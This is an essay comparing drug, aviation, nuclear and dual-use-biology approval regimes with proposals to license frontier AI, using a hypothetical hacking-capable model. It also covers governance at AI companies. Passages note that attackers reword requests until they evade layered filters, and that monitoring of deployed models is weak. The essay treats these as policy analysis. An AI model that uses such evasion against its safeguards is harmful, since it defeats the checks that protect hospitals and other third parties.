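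In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law. He predicted about 40 a year, but the actual number was about 16. He found little sign that the law had kept many ineffective drugs off the market, since doctors had already tended to abandon them. He estimated that the law's net effect on patients was like a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases. In the same period, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful medicines reached British patients years earlier, a difference critics called the "drug lag".

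Another part of the argument is that FDA reviewers are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. A harmful drug has identifiable victims, and Congress holds hearings on its approval. When a good drug is delayed, patients die of a disease they already had, and few people connect their deaths with the decision. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence than patients would want.

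Peltzman's critics replied that new drug introductions had already been declining before the law took effect and fell in other countries too, so his prediction attributed to the law some of the decline caused by scientific difficulty and the shock of thalidomide. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, and still attributed a substantial part of the fall in research productivity to American regulation. Another objection is that the number of new drugs is a poor measure of health benefits, because one important medicine may be worth more than ten near-copies. Mandatory trials also produce knowledge that companies might not pay for on their own, including proof that a popular treatment doesn't work.

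The lag was also partly due to a shortage of reviewers. From 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more of them, and in return the agency agreed to review deadlines. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA had since become faster than its European and Canadian counterparts, with a median first review of 322 days, compared with 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times.

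The FDA is short of staff again, and Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that it has yet to recover from a mass departure in 2025. The agency had also tried to speed up reviews of favoured drugs with priority vouchers. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval by November 2026, when unnamed sources told Reuters that new applications were not advancing. The FDA said work under the programme was continuing.

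A recent dispute shows why neither side can settle the matter from individual cases. In the summer of 2026, an FDA advisory committee voted 9–3 against recommending deramiocel, a cell therapy for the heart damage caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The mother of one trial patient told BioSpace, in *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust*, that her son's heart function had declined before treatment and had been stable in the five years since. She said he would lose the therapy without approval. In November, the FDA refused to approve it for the second time. If the therapy works, he is one of the people the drug lag harms. But his stable heart function cannot show that it works, because nobody knows how he would have done without it.

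### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

Several proposals would give a regulator similar power over the most capable AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for requiring approval before a large training run and again before deployment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes reaching a similar arrangement gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and share their test results, and regulators might later decide whether a high-risk model could be released. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

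In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine approval regulation for frontier AI. They define it as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments, and conclude that a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI badly. The regulator would have trouble defining the product, since several companies may contribute to one system. Some possible harms are too poorly understood to assign probabilities to, and a harm may spread well beyond the person using the model. They don't rule out approval, and expect better testing and experience with lighter forms of regulation to make it more workable.

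A 2026 Cato Institute commentary opposes a licensing agency for AI, warning that large companies would come to influence it and that it would punish those out of political favour. Even so, the commentary prefers the FDA's procedure to the informal review of AI models that the White House adopted in 2026, because the FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks and its decisions can be appealed.

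The FDA's written grounds and deadlines didn't stop its positions from changing with the people in charge, but they did let outsiders see the changes. After the commissioner left in May 2026, the agency's temporary leaders told uniQure that existing data on its gene therapy for Huntington's disease could support an application, contradicting the agency's advice of November 2025. They also agreed to reconsider a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome that the FDA had rejected in February.

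A drug has a fixed composition, a named use and effects that a trial can measure, and how far the approval procedure could transfer to AI depends on whether AI systems share these features.

The FDA accepts a trial as adequate only if the drug tested has a standard identity, strength, quality and purity. The developer of a general-purpose model can meet an even stricter standard by keeping the model fixed, because copies of the same weights are identical. But the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that can break into hospital networks, may change its filters every week and connect it to new tools. A drug company needs the FDA's approval for a major manufacturing change before it sells the resulting drug. An AI regulator would need a similar rule about which changes require a new decision, with an exception for urgent security repairs, but the rule wouldn't work once the weights were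 public.

The clearest difference between a drug and a general-purpose model is that the model has no named use. The FDA judges whether a pill is safe and effective for the disease, dose and patients on its label, and weighs the harm against that benefit. Heron can both write payroll software and attack a hospital, so there is no single benefit to weigh against the risk. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for diseases that aren't on its label, but a trained professional still decides whether a patient gets it. An AI regulator could drop the test of effectiveness and judge only safety, by listing specific dangers, such as help with break-ins, and asking whether the safeguards keep the risk of each acceptably low.

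Some of Heron's effects can be measured, but the rarest and worst are hard to detect in a trial. As a rule of thumb, when a harm has not occurred in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be about one in 1,000. If Heron handled a million requests in a pilot without assisting a break-in, the true rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 a week for a service that receives a billion requests a week.

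Even this calculation is too optimistic, since it assumes that later users will resemble those in the pilot. Attackers search for requests that will get past a filter, and drug trials have no equivalent because patients do not look for the one dose that will make a pill fail. Trial volunteers also accept a known risk in the hope of a benefit, but the patients of a hospital that Heron attacks never agreed to take part.

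The parts of the FDA's system that depend least on clinical trials therefore transfer best to AI. A regulator could put Heron on hold for missing information without first proving that it was dangerous, explain the order within 30 days and answer the developer's complete response within another 30. It could check that an application was complete before starting a long review and, if it refused approval, list every deficiency it had found. The developer could then correct the deficiencies, withdraw or ask for a hearing. Restricted distribution and expanded access could also work for a hosted model. For example, hospital security teams could get access while everyone else waits.

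The regulator would still have to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. The FDA lets a first trial begin by default because the trial exposes only a few dozen volunteers to the drug, under medical supervision, but it requires explicit approval before a sale that could expose millions. Internal deployment of Heron may be less contained than a first trial, because a model that can break into networks may affect outsiders before any customer has access. A rule that allowed internal use if the regulator didn't respond within 30 days would be safe only if the regulator had enough qualified staff to read the application in time.

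## How aviation, nuclear power and dual-use biology withhold permission

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft in the United States, doesn't have the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the model for 20 months.

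### Three approvals for one aircraft

Before a new American airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must approve it at three levels. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. The agency can suspend one kind of approval and leave the others in place, for instance by refusing to certify newly built aircraft while older ones keep flying.

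A manufacturer seeking a type certificate first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply, normally those in force on the application date. It then shows through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so it can refuse a design even if it meets every specific standard. A similar clause in an AI developer's safety framework would cover dangers that nobody had thought to list.

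An airliner must be able to keep flying and land safely after any single failure, and after any combination of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be extremely improbable. FAA guidance puts "extremely improbable" at about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could confirm this rate directly, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers combine the failure rates of separate parts. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, but only if the failures are independent.

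Under *Special conditions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA writes extra standards when an aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules don't adequately address. These standards must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, and they apply at first to one model. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards* set special conditions for a small jet called the Javelin, which would also have covered any later model that had the same feature and was added to the same certificate.

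Special conditions let the FAA judge a new technology without waiting years for a general rule, but the agency has to write them when it knows least about how the technology fails. In 2007, it wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries overheated badly. The FAA grounded the American 787s for three months while Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

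Manufacturers also have to fly an aircraft before they can show that it is safe. The FAA allows this under an experimental certificate, which permits flights for purposes such as research, crew training or showing that a design meets the rules. The operator may not carry paying passengers or cargo, and must normally avoid densely populated areas and busy air routes. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights for the MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

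### What the delegated review of the 737 MAX missed

Under the FAA's delegation programme, Organization Designation Authorization, a unit inside a company does certification work with the FAA's authority. The unit's members know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could, but they work for the company that wants the approval.

In 2017, the FAA approved the MAX as a new version of the 737, a design it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To meet an FAA rule on handling, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

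The FAA's final review (2022) lists the main faults in this design. MCAS relied on a single sensor, could activate repeatedly, and could move the tail too far. A false sensor reading triggered it on both flights that crashed. Boeing had made the system much more powerful during development and assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds.

The FAA asked an international team of regulators and NASA specialists to examine how it had approved the system. The team found that MCAS had never been evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). Insurance Journal (2019) also reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the design, and that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who held FAA authority.

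The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA decides how closely to supervise a system based on how new and dangerous it appears, but it depended on Boeing for that information about MCAS. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), an international review panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about the system to judge Boeing's certification plan.

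### The grounding of March 2019

After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a repair, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency thought this left enough time to fix the software, but a second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019.

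China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March, explaining that it could not exclude similar causes for the two crashes (EASA, 2019). According to *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019), the FAA at first supported the aircraft, then reversed itself on 13 March, when President Trump announced the American grounding. By then the FAA had new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that the crashes might share a cause. EASA had grounded the aircraft a day earlier without waiting for such evidence. If the fault had been less visible, the gap could have been months.

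The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect immediately, though aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The agency stated its legal authority, its evidence and the penalties for disobeying. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

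The FAA still allowed flights without passengers to places where airlines could store or repair the aircraft, and it could issue experimental certificates for testing design changes. The equivalent for an AI model would be a quarantine that still allowed repairs and testing. The order did not list the repairs needed, and it would last until the FAA decided that the emergency no longer required it. That was reasonable while nobody was sure of the cause, but the FAA had to decide later what conditions the aircraft must meet to return to service.

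### The conditions for return

The FAA published its proposed conditions in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions, including some from victims' families, pilots' unions, foreign regulators and Boeing. The final rule, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), required airlines to do the following before each grounded aircraft flew again:

- Install new software that uses both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone.
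- Adopt revised emergency procedures, and install an alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree.
- Separate certain wires, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers to check that the aircraft is ready.

Pilots also needed new training, including time in a full flight simulator. The FAA and regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union had concluded this after airline pilots with varied experience tried the new procedures.

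This time, the FAA had an independent board, whose members had no part in the original approval, review the redesign. The board included experts from the Air Force, NASA and a government transport laboratory, as well as FAA specialists who had not worked on the MAX. The FAA resolved every problem that the board said had to be fixed before the aircraft returned to service.

Some commenters, including families of people killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, questioned whether the MAX should have MCAS at all, or wanted it to keep working after a sensor failed. The FAA replied that pilots can fly and land the MAX safely with MCAS off, so turning it off is an acceptable response to a failure. This is a stronger answer than promising that the sensors will rarely fail.

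Boeing influenced the second review too. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee reported that the company had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails, a question Boeing's original assessment had got wrong.

On 18 November 2020, the FAA issued *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), which lifted the grounding in stages. The order stopped applying immediately to new aircraft built to the corrected design. For the existing American fleet, it ended two days later, when the repair rule took effect. The grounding had been the longest of any jetliner in American history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). Other countries made their own decisions, and China did not let the MAX fly again until 2023.

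### How Boeing regained its authority

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. It began to return this power in September 2025 by letting Boeing and FAA inspectors issue certificates in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports that over eight months the two groups made comparable findings about production quality. On 20 July 2026, the agency let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

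When a regulator and a delegated reviewer alternate weeks, the regulator can easily check the reviewer's work by comparing two sets of findings from the same factory. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both groups overlook. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and they may be less careful later. The FAA said it would continue its inspections and audits.

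Safety changes prompted by the crashes have taken even longer to reach the whole fleet. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) reports that the FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, more than nine years after Boeing introduced it. AVweb describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of a 2020 reform law, which include more study of safety and of how pilots respond. The approval also requires airlines to fit every existing MAX with better protection against false sensor readings by October 2029. The FAA can thus use a new approval to raise the standard for aircraft it approved years earlier.

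### The 2024 grounding and the cap on production

In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug, but this hold lasted less than three weeks, because inspectors knew what to look for and airlines could check each aircraft separately.

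Missing bolts also suggested that the factory was working badly. The FAA left the MAX's type certificate in force, so Boeing could keep building and selling the plane, but the agency capped production at 38 aircraft a month until inspectors were satisfied. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations, according to Fortune (2025). That is a small fraction of the price of one MAX, so the cap gave Boeing a much stronger reason to improve.

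The FAA raised its limit on Boeing's 737 Max production to 42 planes a month in October 2025. In May 2026, it approved a rise to 47 after what Boeing calls a capstone review. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing first tested its production system at the higher rate, then FAA inspectors reviewed the lines. The FAA made a separate decision on Boeing's authority to certify its own planes, which it partly restored in September 2025, when the limit was still 38 (Virginia Business, *FAA restores Boeing's self-certification for 737 Max, 787*, 2025).

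Boeing has permission to build 47 aircraft a month but cannot yet do so reliably. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes this to slow wing production. In October 2026, Boeing's chief executive said the company now expected to stabilize at 47 and move to 52 during 2027, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). A new production line must also pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

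It is hard to say how much the cap itself improved quality, because Boeing built fewer than 38 aircraft a month for much of 2024, partly due to a strike, and replaced its senior managers in the same period.

### Low-power licences for nuclear reactors

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission can let a company load fuel into a new reactor and test it before approving full operation. A low-power licence usually limits the reactor to 5% of its rated heat output. At that level the fuel accumulates far less radioactive material, so an accident would release less of it. The fuel also produces less heat after shutdown, which would give operators more time to respond. The commission can therefore issue the licence before it has judged the plans for evacuating people nearby.

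The tests can reveal problems with people as well as equipment. In June 1989, during low-power tests at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, a valve fault caused conditions in which the test plan required operators to shut the reactor down. They didn't do so promptly, and the commission stopped the tests until the company had dealt with the problem. Seabrook received its full-power licence the following March.

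A low-power reactor test can't be completely undone. The Shoreham plant on Long Island began such tests in 1985, although the county had refused to take part in evacuation planning. The plant never entered commercial service, and in 1989 its owner agreed to sell it to New York State for one dollar. The tests had made the reactor radioactive, so dismantling it cost far more than if it had never run.

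### The H5N1 influenza papers

Aircraft and reactors are physical objects that an owner can park or shut down. Dual-use biology, meaning research that could help people or be used to harm them, also produces information that anyone can copy.

In 2011, two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States and Japan. H5N1 had rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to know whether it could cause a pandemic and which changes health workers should watch for. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

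In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government agreed and asked the journals to comply, but it could not simply order them to. The journals said their response would depend on a plan for sharing the full papers with scientists who needed them.

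Nobody managed to build such a system. Someone would have had to decide which of thousands of researchers and health officials in many countries qualified, and then stop those who did from passing the details on. Many people had already seen the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

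The advisory board reconsidered in March, after the authors had revised their papers and given it more information. It now judged that the papers would not immediately enable someone to cause a pandemic, and that knowing the mutations could help health workers monitor the virus. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had required him to obtain an export licence.

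The reversal did not prove that the first recommendation was wrong. The board had better information in March, but the alternative to full publication was a system of restricted access that did not exist. The dissenting members still thought Fouchier's paper too dangerous to publish. The months of delay gave people time to argue about the risk, and influenza researchers paused this kind of experiment for about a year, but the board made its decision after the experiments in the paper had been done.

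### What carries over to AI, and what does not

An AI regulator could borrow the FAA's separate approvals. It could approve Heron, the imaginary AI model, inspect the developer's system for testing updates, and withhold only the versions that fail. It could also copy the production cap by limiting how many customers Heron serves until the developer shows that it can investigate every alarm. A cap works well in a factory because each extra aircraft carries a similar risk of a missing bolt. But most of the danger from Heron comes from a few users, so capping the number of customers helps only if it keeps those users out.

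AI companies do much of their own testing, so the MAX is a useful warning about how to divide that work. If one evaluator tests Heron's weights, another tests its filter and a third reads the monitoring plan, they may all miss a fault in how the parts work together. At least one outsider needs to test the whole system, and needs to know what it can do before deciding which checks to leave to the company. A regulator could also take turns with the developer's testers, as the FAA did with Boeing, if its staff were skilled enough to find faults independently.

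Regulators get much better feedback about airliners than about AI models. A crash is almost impossible to hide. Investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, and they can calculate an accident rate from the number of flights. If an attacker uses code written by Heron to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may not notice for months and may never learn which model wrote it. Heron's developer can search its own logs, but it has none for copies that run elsewhere. A year without a known accident is therefore only weak evidence that Heron is safe, though it would be good evidence for a busy fleet of aircraft.

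The FAA's method of combining failure rates is also less reliable against an attacker. Suppose Heron has two filters that each miss one in 1,000 harmful requests. Together they would miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until it passes both, then share the wording with others.

A low-power licence reduces risk because a reactor running at low power produces less radioactive material. Heron has no equivalent setting. It is just as good at breaking into a network when 50 engineers use it as when 50 million customers do, so a small pilot limits the number of users but not Heron's most dangerous ability. The pilot can still show whether staff follow their own rules, as the Seabrook tests did. Even if full permission never comes, the code Heron wrote will remain, much as starting the reactor at Shoreham had lasting effects.

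The H5N1 dispute most resembles a decision about publishing a model's weights, because no one can recall a published paper or a downloaded file. The weights may be the harder case, since a reader of the influenza papers would still need a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, while someone with Heron's weights would need only enough computing power. Hosting the model lets its developer provide access without releasing the weights, an option the journals lacked. The developer still needs a way to decide who gets access, and should have it working before announcing that access will be restricted.

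## Who may refuse a release, and what makes the refusal lawful

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX whether or not Boeing agreed. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to withhold a model, so a lot depends on which of their people can say no and who can reverse the decision. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model that can break into hospital networks, is two weeks from launch when testers report what it can do. The power to stop the launch could sit in five places:

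| Who decides | What they know | What they stand to lose | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The model's faults, often before anyone else | Bonuses and a launch they have worked towards | Any senior manager |
| Safety officer | Test results and the state of the safeguards | Their job and their influence | Usually the chief executive |
| Chief executive | The whole business, but the tests mainly through summaries | Revenue, market position and the value of their shares | The board |
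| Board committee | What managers report to it | Reputation, and sometimes a lawsuit | The full board, or whoever elects it |
| Outside body | What the company or the law lets it see | Public trust, if it is too slow or too lenient | Courts and lawmakers |

The people who know most about Heron also depend most on its launch. Directors and outside bodies have less to lose from a delay, but they usually learn about the break-ins from the managers they are meant to check, just as the FAA learned about MCAS from Boeing. Moving the decision away from the product team therefore helps only if whoever takes it over also gets the test results. A company can also let more people stop a launch than restart it. Heron's safety officer could order a hold alone, for instance, but lifting it against her advice would take a board vote.

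### Anthropic's safety officer and its Trust

Under Anthropic's policy in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the company's safety framework, made deployment decisions. According to the text quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff write a report on a model's capabilities and send it to these two, who make the final decision.

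Under the current policy, the same two people still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). They need approval from both the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create. GovAI suggested that Anthropic also require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability.

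Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He knows the technology well, and as a co-founder he can oppose the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can, but he also has far more money at stake in a launch. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists him as holding about 242 million shares, and each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the company's stock market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

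Anthropic designed the Trust to provide independence. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and they can elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive. They can replace directors who refuse to do so, but that is a slow way to stop a launch two weeks away.

Anthropic gave the Trust more direct powers in April 2026. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These powers help with the trustees' main weakness, their dependence on the company for information, but they still don't include a general veto over releases.

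The trustees' expertise is another limit. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Just before the sale, the company issued one special share to an entity its co-founders own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares exist. The Trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders effectively choose the other three, so outside investors can't force a release by voting.

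The founders and other shareholders can, however, remove the Trust. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. NPR reports that dissolving it now requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' powers.

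Outside shareholders would find it hard to defend the Trust. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year, and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. In a company worth more than $1 trillion, few investors could hold that much. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

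In October 2026 the members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq doesn't require Anthropic's nominating committee, which nominates directors, to be fully independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

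After the listing, staff could also see each day what a delay might cost. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though some own far more than others. Employees who weren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth remained tied to the share price.

The first evidence suggests that investors will not punish caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after news of the six-week training delay. But investors were also hearing rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption. The company was also postponing a model it had not yet built, which is an easier test of investors' tolerance than withdrawing a product that customers already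 pay for.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of experts, advises whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its main business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied that the change protected the nonprofit's charitable mission. Under OpenAI's understandings with them, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can require changes to a model's safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

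The committee therefore has an express power that Anthropic's Trust lacks. If it received the testers' report on Heron on a Monday, it could stop the launch that week. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee is less independent of the company than this suggests. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's. But in October 2025, every other Foundation director, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both boards. A committee made up mostly of the company's directors may hesitate to block a launch they have already discussed and supported.

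OpenAI's history also shows that legal authority can achieve little without support inside the company. In November 2023, its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. A committee that halts Heron may face similar pressure, especially if employees expect to sell shares after the launch.

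### When directors may give up revenue

Directors of American companies have wide freedom to turn down revenue. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a legitimate decision if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict and acted in good faith. Heron's directors could explain that an attack on a hospital would bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. A court would be very unlikely to overrule them, even if a rival took the market while they waited.

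Directors would have less protection if they said they were sacrificing shareholders' money purely to benefit other people. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's controlling owners had adopted to preserve its community-service culture. The court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't openly reject the aim of increasing its value for shareholders.

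Directors have the least freedom when the company is being sold, because they must usually seek the best price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis said Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by rejecting it, even if they distrusted Musk.

A public benefit corporation removes much of this difficulty because its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware law, directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a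 director a conflict of interest.

Public benefit status permits Heron's directors to withhold the capability but rarely compels them to. They could weigh the risks, release it and still satisfy the law, and hospital patients couldn't sue over the balance they struck. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this lack of direct accountability to people other than shareholders as a reason for creating the Trust.

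Shareholders of a benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance safety and profit. They could claim that the directors neglected either one, though both claims would be hard to win. Suing is much easier if the company is listed, because shares worth $2 million are then enough to bring a claim. If it is private, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion.

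Directors can also be too permissive. Boeing's shareholders sued its board for failing to monitor the safety of its aircraft, and in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the main claim over the 737 MAX to proceed. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Heron's directors would run a similar risk if they had no system for hearing about dangerous test results, or heard about the break-ins and did nothing.

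Earlier promises can make a lawful delay expensive. If the company had promised customers Heron by 1 March, it might owe them compensation unless the contract allowed a delay for safety. It might also mislead investors if it kept repeating that date after deciding to hold the model, though merely missing the date wouldn't mislead them. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that a delay surprised them.

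### Refusing a government customer

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department was about how the department could use a model it already had. In November 2024, Anthropic made Claude available to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a military software contractor. The department later wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

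The department argued that the law and elected leaders should determine how the military operates, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with personal data. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* criticizes the phrase "any lawful use" for leaving open what it permits and who decides.

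Talks broke down in February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. Normally a company can decline a contract term, and the government can then buy from someone else. The designation went further because it threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

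On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues. She found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. Her order did not require the department to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

The injunction didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic had also challenged a designation made under a different statute in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. NPR's November account of the dispute mentioned no settlement or final ruling, so the legality of the designation appears undecided.

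The Institute for Law & AI proposes that Congress, rather than suppliers, decide such questions. Congress would ban AI from specified government uses, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, unless it approved a particular system. The executive branch could still build and test a system, then submit the test results, safeguards and list of permitted users to Congress for a vote. The institute concedes that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems, and recommends giving Congress its own technical office. The proposal would give refusals a public basis that one company's contract terms lack, but Congress would first have to enact it.

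### Employees who refuse or report

California law protects an engineer who refuses to switch off Heron's filter for the launch if switching it off would break the law, but not if the refusal is based only on conscience. It also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation to a government agency or to a manager who can investigate.

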